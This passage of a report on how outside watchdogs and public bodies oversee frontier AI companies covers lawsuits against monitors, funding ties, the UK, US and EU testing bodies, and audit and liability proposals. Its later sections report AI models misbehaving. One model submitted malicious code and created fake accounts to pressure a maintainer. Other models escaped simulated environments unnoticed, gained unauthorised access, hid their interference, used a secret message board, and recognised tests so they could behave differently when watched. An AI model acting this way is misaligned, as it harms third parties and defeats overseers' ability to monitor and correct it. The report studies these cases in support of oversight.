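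The size of the request may be the biggest obstacle. California judges can decline to decide a UCL case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and they have done so in disputes over how to finance healthcare. Halting frontier AI development is a much larger question than the ones those courts declined to decide, and the companies can argue that it belongs to Congress or the state legislature. The groups could answer that they only want the companies to stop breaking existing law. A judge could more easily write and enforce a narrower order, such as one barring tests of dangerous agents without proper isolation and monitoring.

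Even if the groups win, a court can award them only an injunction and the return of money taken from them, not civil penalties or damages for the public. But if the case survives an early attempt to dismiss it, the groups can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony from OpenAI insiders even though he lost.

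## Reprisals, funding and the independence of monitors

Companies can also sue their critics. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, more than two years before the group counted sexualised pictures generated by Grok, and the case is still on appeal.

### X's lawsuit against CCDH

CCDH had reported 100 paying Twitter accounts for hateful posts and found that the company did nothing about 99 of them. Elon Musk, who had just renamed Twitter X, said the company had lost more than half its advertising revenue since the previous October. X asked the court for unspecified damages and an order barring CCDH from its data, according to Fortune's *Musk sues anti hate speech nonprofit for illegally scraping Twitter X servers* (2023).

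X wrote that CCDH was running a "scare campaign" of false and misleading claims to drive advertisers away. But X did not sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of CCDH's statements at issue. According to Heygate, it sued instead for breach of contract, violation of the federal anti-hacking law, interference with X's contracts, and inducing someone else to break a contract. The breach-of-contract claim was about scraping (collecting posts automatically), which X's terms forbade.

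Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH in March 2024. He wrote that X had sued "in order to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp." and had carefully avoided calling those publications defamatory (passage reproduced by YubaNet). Free-speech groups had argued in a supporting brief that companies should not use contract claims to recover money for reputational harm caused by criticism (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal judge dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s lawsuit against nonprofit researchers*). The ruling does not give researchers a general right to scrape, and X can still close their accounts.

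X appealed, and several organisations asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Nayar's article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By the start of October 2026 the judges had held a hearing, where they seemed sceptical of X's claims. One doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

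A company can make monitoring expensive even if it doesn't win such a case. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that X is suing in several countries, said it had spent millions of dollars on the legal fight. In December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the suits in Ireland and Singapore, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)).

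There is little evidence on how such suits affect other researchers. In September 2023, soon after X sued CCDH, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. They reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, and most feared that X would sue them. X had also ended free access to its data that year, which probably stopped more projects than fear of being sued did. People whose work had suffered were the most likely to answer, and without a response rate the counts don't measure how common the problem was.

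### US visa restrictions

The US government has also acted against people who study online platforms. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. An internal memorandum extended them to any foreign national "complicit in" censorship. In December, after the European Commission fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States, saying they had led organised efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounted these events in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

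Only one of the five, the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, had held official power over platforms. The others were Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Clare Melford, whose organisation rated news sites for disinformation risk; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse. The government's argument that it is protecting Americans from foreign coercion is therefore stronger in Breton's case than in the others', since they could only publish, campaign or help people take legal action.

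Ahmed is a lawful permanent resident of the US, so Rubio declared him deportable. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* reports that on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Ahmed cites the Grok study when he defends his work, but CCDH published it a month after Rubio's decision, so it cannot have been the reason.

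The coalition sued on behalf of its roughly 500 members in 47 countries. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury (Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026)). In its filings, the coalition gave examples, rather than a count, of foreign members who had narrowed their research, turned down public speaking or planned to leave the country. It also said it had suspended its own in-person events in the US.

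In July 2026 Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalising one side of a public debate. On 4 November the court ruled that the suspension also covered a paragraph the parties had disputed since August, according to the filings on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page.

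Ahmed did worse in his own case, which Judge Loretta Preska dismissed on 8 September. She said a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction, although she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action". She kept his protection from detention in force for five business days (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). CCDH asked her to extend that protection (Center for Countering Digital Hate, *We will not be silenced*, 2026).

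Rubio's stated reasons concerned social media, not tests of AI models. But in December 2025 the State Department also told consular officers to check whether people applying for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked on "compliance, and trust and safety". Some AI companies' own safety staff would fit that description.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it (NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025)), as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. One was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time. OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark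 Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none, according to a report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also demanded Encode's documents about SB 53 and the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. But he said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring (Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025)).

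OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors because Encode had sided with Musk in court. He said that serving papers through a sheriff was normal, and that OpenAI had only commented on how to harmonise SB 53 with other standards and had not opposed it (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

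Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions to Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting him. It does not account for the request about SB 53, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to a donor. The explanation is even weaker for the Midas Project. According to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit.

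In US federal courts, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but must ask a judge to enforce it if the recipient objects. Calvin said that Encode had objected to its subpoena and handed over nothing. The three-person organisation still had to find lawyers. They worked for free, which Calvin thought saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Some groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them.

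The best-known targets continued their work. Four months after Johnston went public about his subpoena, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and Calvin backed the group's reading of the framework. Groups that give up attract less notice, and researchers who decide not to start a project leave no record. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, lost its funding and leadership under pressure from a congressional inquiry and private lawsuits, and wound down in 2024.

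### Who pays the monitors

Even a heavy-handed subpoena can ask a fair question, and readers of a watchdog's report should know who paid for it. X had made a similar charge before it sued CCDH, saying that its competitors funded the group. CCDH denied it. The main monitors' disclosures and other public records show these ties:

| Monitor | Main funding | Ties to AI companies or their owners |
|---|---|---|
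| Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin in 2021 | Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder, led Anthropic's first large funding round |
| METR | Donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project | Takes no payment for evaluations, but accepts free model access and computing credits. Its founder used to work at OpenAI |
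| Redwood Research | More than $20 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | That funder's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic |
| Encode | Grants, including from the Future of Life Institute | Indirect, through the institute's donors |
| Midas Project | Donations | Stated that no OpenAI competitor supported its 2025 report on the company |
| CCDH | Foundations and public donations | Says it takes no money from technology companies |
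| Irregular | Investors and fees | AI developers are its customers |

OpenAI could link Musk to Encode through the Future of Life Institute, but Musk's 2015 gift to the institute is poor evidence that he directed Encode's lobbying ten years later. The ties to Anthropic are more current, because Tallinn and Moskovitz gain if the company prospers. More ties may form, because Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and AI safety groups are likely recipients. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The group backs candidates and does not audit models, but it wants many of the same laws as watchdogs do.

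Funding has not had a simple effect on monitors' findings. The Future of Life Institute gave Musk's xAI an F despite his donation. It gave Anthropic its highest grade, which could reflect better practices, sympathy for the company or both.

The case of Epoch AI, a research group, shows how undisclosed funding can damage trust even in accurate work. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored above 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Four months later, Epoch tested the released o3 and published a score of about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, which may explain the gap. The result embarrassed Epoch's funder, but outsiders still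 had only the two organisations' word that OpenAI had not trained on the problems.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR needed OpenAI's permission to study the Hugging Face attack, and a group that loses such access can no longer do this kind of study. Paying evaluators from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would remove their dependence on companies for fees but not for access.

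### OpenAI's charge of coordination

In April 2026, weeks before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate "anti-competitive" and "improper" behaviour by Musk and his associates. He accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI. Lia Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that he relied on a New Yorker article saying Musk had hired investigators to collect damaging material on Sam Altman. Bonta's office said only that it was reviewing the letter, and spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond.

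The article supports the claim that Musk was running a campaign against Altman, but it contains much less about Zuckerberg. Two other facts suggest coordination. Musk reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, and Meta had urged Bonta two months earlier to block OpenAI's restructuring. But OpenAI's own court filing on the bid acknowledged that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed up to it. Two competitors who gain from OpenAI's troubles would also attack it without an agreement. None of this shows that either man paid or directed a watchdog.

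### When the source of the money matters

Some monitors are hostile to the companies they monitor. Leaked planning notes from early 2024 listed "Kill Musk's Twitter" among CCDH's priorities. AI Forensics and The New York Times separately reached results broadly similar to the group's figures on Grok, so its hostility alone is not a reason to reject those figures. CCDH's motive matters more for its estimate of images of children, which depends heavily on the group's own classification.

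A finding that others can check stands regardless of who paid for it, but checking it doesn't reveal what the monitor left out. Suppose two companies' models each fail 10 of 50 tests, and a monitor funded by one company publishes all 10 of the rival's failures but only two of its funder's. Anyone can repeat the 12 published tests, confirm every result, and still wrongly conclude that the rival's model is five times worse. A monitor can address suspicions of selective reporting by announcing its tests in advance and publishing every result, including the passes.

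Findings also differ in how much of them a stranger can check:

| Finding | What a stranger can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit for lying | Both figures, in xAI's own documents | Very little |
| OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex | The wording of the framework and the system card | No facts, though the meaning is disputed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs | All the transcripts | That the researchers chose the scenario fairly |
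| The AI Safety Index grades | The evidence and the method of averaging | The reviewers' individual judgements |
| About 1,200 OpenAI agents used a secret message board | Whether the account fits what Hugging Face saw | OpenAI's records and METR's reading of them |
| DeepSeek's model gave out information useful for bioweapons | Whether the model refuses harmful requests in general | Anthropic's questions and scores |

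Some of the most serious findings are among those that depend most on trust, because their evidence is too dangerous or sensitive to publish. For these findings, the evaluator's funding and access matter a great deal, and the best available check is for a second evaluator with different funders to repeat the work on the same evidence.

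## What official overseers can do that outsiders cannot

Public bodies can examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish, and a few can force a company to hand it over. The bodies leading this work on frontier models are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US centre called CAISI until recently, and the EU's AI Office, which is the only one of the three with legal power over developers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
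|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them promoting AI research and industry |
| Access to unreleased models | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Can demand it, but lawyers dispute whether this covers internal testing |
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines |
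| One result | Found Claude Mythos Preview significantly better at multi-step cyberattacks | Found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak | Sent information requests to more than 30 companies |

### Two testers without legal powers

The British government set up its institute, UK AISI, in 2023. UK AISI reports that its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Companies have given it access to models before release. For example, it worked with Anthropic to test whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the public an assessment of that model's hacking skills from someone other than its maker.

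UK AISI depends on companies' consent, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute also keeps some companies' secrets. One recent model appears in its results only as DERWENT, and the institute has not said who made it. Its main advantages over a non-profit are steady public money and help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

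Official testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 then submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. The institute published an incident report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

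The US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a much weaker position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it has no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there.

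Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, its silence already hurts outside monitors, who could previously compare companies' claims with its published tests of models such as DeepSeek's.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day, so a single violation could reach California's $1 million maximum in four days.

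### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers. Mills gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

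The Office has also asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. OpenAI likewise answered California's subpoena mostly with public material.

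A company's answer to a formal request is more credible because the AI Act lets the Commission fine the company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that misstates its test results to the AI Office therefore takes a legal risk. Outsiders who grade companies on published documents have to assume that the documents are true.

The AI Office's reach is still uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think it doesn't, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires makers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption applies, the Office will have no more right than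 a campaign group to know what happens in a company's internal tests.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had not announced any such step, any fine, or any evaluation of a particular model.

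Outside experts have helped shape the European Commission's questions. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that after the panel's special meeting in October, its members contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

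The Commission's account of the panel's work mentions no qualified alert, the formal warning that the panel can issue, and no complaint from a downstream provider has become public. AI Forensics asked the Office to investigate xAI over Grok, but the Office has announced no action in response. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that were already in the news, so there is no sign yet that an outside complaint has triggered enforcement under these powers.

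### Models that recognise tests

Public bodies and outsiders share the problem that a model may suspect it is being tested, and legal powers cannot fix this. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figure in its account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

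This matters if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects one in a share *s* of the runs, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does, and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The evaluator measures

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

As an invented example, a model might misbehave 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the test finds misbehaviour in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it misbehaves there about 18% of the time, ten times as often. Running the test more often does not help much. A thousand runs would include only about 40 in which the model didn't suspect a test, and those runs might be unusual in other ways.

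The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. If *a* and *b* are equal, suspicion does not distort the result. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect of suspicion as well as its frequency, and the effect is harder to measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

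Even evaluators with privileged access can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. An outsider with black-box access would find this harder to judge, because it may not see the reasoning in which a model mentions that it suspects a test.

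A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model thought it was in a test.

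Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check too. The institute measured how difficult a maths problem each model could solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. In another experiment, models tried to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

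Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

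The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the centre of oversight. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in live use, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. Most of this requires records that only the developer has, so it would give a regulator that can demand them a greater advantage over outsiders.

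### Private regulators, liability or public enforcement

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private bodies to do most of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments require AI companies to "purchase regulatory services from a private regulator". As Gallagher summarises it, the government sets the desired outcomes, and competing private bodies that it licenses and oversees develop the technical methods to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and public regulators lack the specialised knowledge to do this themselves.

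A private regulator would have more power than an auditor because it would set detailed rules as well as check them. Competition should push private regulators to find cheaper and better methods. But if companies choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one, much as factories in Gujarat hired auditors who reported that the factories complied. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it could tell that the regulator was failing. It can judge car safety by counting crashes, but it can't wait for AI catastrophes to judge an AI regulator, so it would still need its own expert testers.

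Advocates of liability would rely on the threat of lawsuits after harm occurs. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes the case in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts, so Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that revealed it. In simplified form:

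punitive damages = *p* × *L* ÷ *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the company's conduct causes a catastrophe, *L* is the loss no court could recover, and *c* is the chance that the same conduct causes a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. Suppose skipping a safeguard creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If it also creates a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident, the court would add $10 billion to the damages for that accident.

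Liability has the advantage that nobody has to write technical rules in advance, and the Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of smaller accident Weil has in mind. But courts would have to estimate *p*, on which experts disagree enormously, and a ten-fold change in *p* changes the damages ten-fold. Liability would also fail as a deterrent if the danger produced no smaller accidents first, or if the company could not pay the $10 billion.

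Other campaigners want outsiders to help public authorities, not replace them. Three European groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results and computing power, because the strictest duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves. Citizen suits over water pollution support the case for public enforcement, since the most regular plaintiffs depended on official findings. But relying on a public body alone is risky because a government can quickly weaken it, as the US centre shows.

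Business groups object to private lawsuits in particular. *Ill-Suited* (2019), a paper on privacy law from the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute, argues that plaintiffs' lawyers abuse the right to sue to extract large settlements. It also argues that private suits let lawyers set policy in place of expert regulators and produce rulings that differ between court districts. The Chamber represents potential defendants, but California's experience with its Unfair Competition Law before 2004 supports the complaint about abuse. The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for AI, because state legislatures and attorneys general can create conflicts without private suits.

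### Audits with graded access

Several proposals would give selected outsiders some of the access that official bodies have. The most detailed is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines an audit as rigorous checking of a company's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

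The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it means | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a broader view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
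| 3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, auditors might examine a model's internals and training, review how the company allocates computing power, and interview its staff. They would check the company's internal use of AI as well as its released products. Because AI systems change constantly, an audit would expire when its main assumptions stopped being true. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation.

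The main objection is that an audit is only as good as the standard it applies, as Gallagher argued about Anthropic's legal framework. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by including best practice among the standards, but someone must still decide what best practice is. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could provide such audits. They know the subject well but have an interest in demand for audits.

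### Tests every six months

Governments can make audits mandatory. The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic backed would require public results from outside tests every six months and impose civil penalties on companies that did not comply, Axios reported. Outsiders would then have regular evidence that did not depend on a company's goodwill, and an official would have the power to act on it.

Six months is a long time between tests, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 a month apart, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Testing after every major change would help more but cost more. Neither schedule would solve the problem of models that can detect when they are being tested. If several states adopted different testing rules, companies could reasonably complain about conflicting demands.

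### Evaluators inside the companies

The EU's AI Office is considering *embedded evaluation*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's six days at OpenAI were a brief version of this. Evaluators who stayed for months could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real internal work, which would directly address the weakness that the 96% figure exposes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models which recognise tests threaten evaluators' ability to understand the risks at all.

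The objection is that evaluators who work beside a company's staff, and need its permission to return, may become reluctant to criticise it. Secrecy makes this worse because readers cannot tell whether a favourable report means that the evaluators found no problems or that they held back criticism. At a workshop in January 2027, the AI Office plans to discuss possible safeguards, including cooling-off periods, rotation of individual evaluators and limits on how long a company may delay publication. It has also asked whether evaluators should publish what access the company refused them. Requiring this would take little effort and would let outsiders see the limits the company had set.

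### A duty to answer complaints

Campaign groups without privileged access would gain more from a right to a reply to their complaints. The AI Act sets no deadline for a reasoned public answer to a complaint. British competition law offers a model. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, government-approved consumer groups can submit a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to harm consumers, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days.

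In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice used this procedure to complain that long-standing customers paid more than new ones for services such as insurance and broadband. The competition authority replied in December with an analysis and recommendations. Under a similar rule for AI, the Midas Project could have learned within three months whether California's attorney general thought OpenAI had broken its framework.

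A duty to reply takes staff away from cases the authority would have chosen itself, which would be hard on an authority with a backlog like that of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If only approved groups had the right to a reply, there would be fewer requests, but the government would then decide which of its critics deserved an answer. An authority might also reply on time but politely refuse to investigate. Prosecutors, too, have legitimate reasons to keep an inquiry secret until they are ready to sue.
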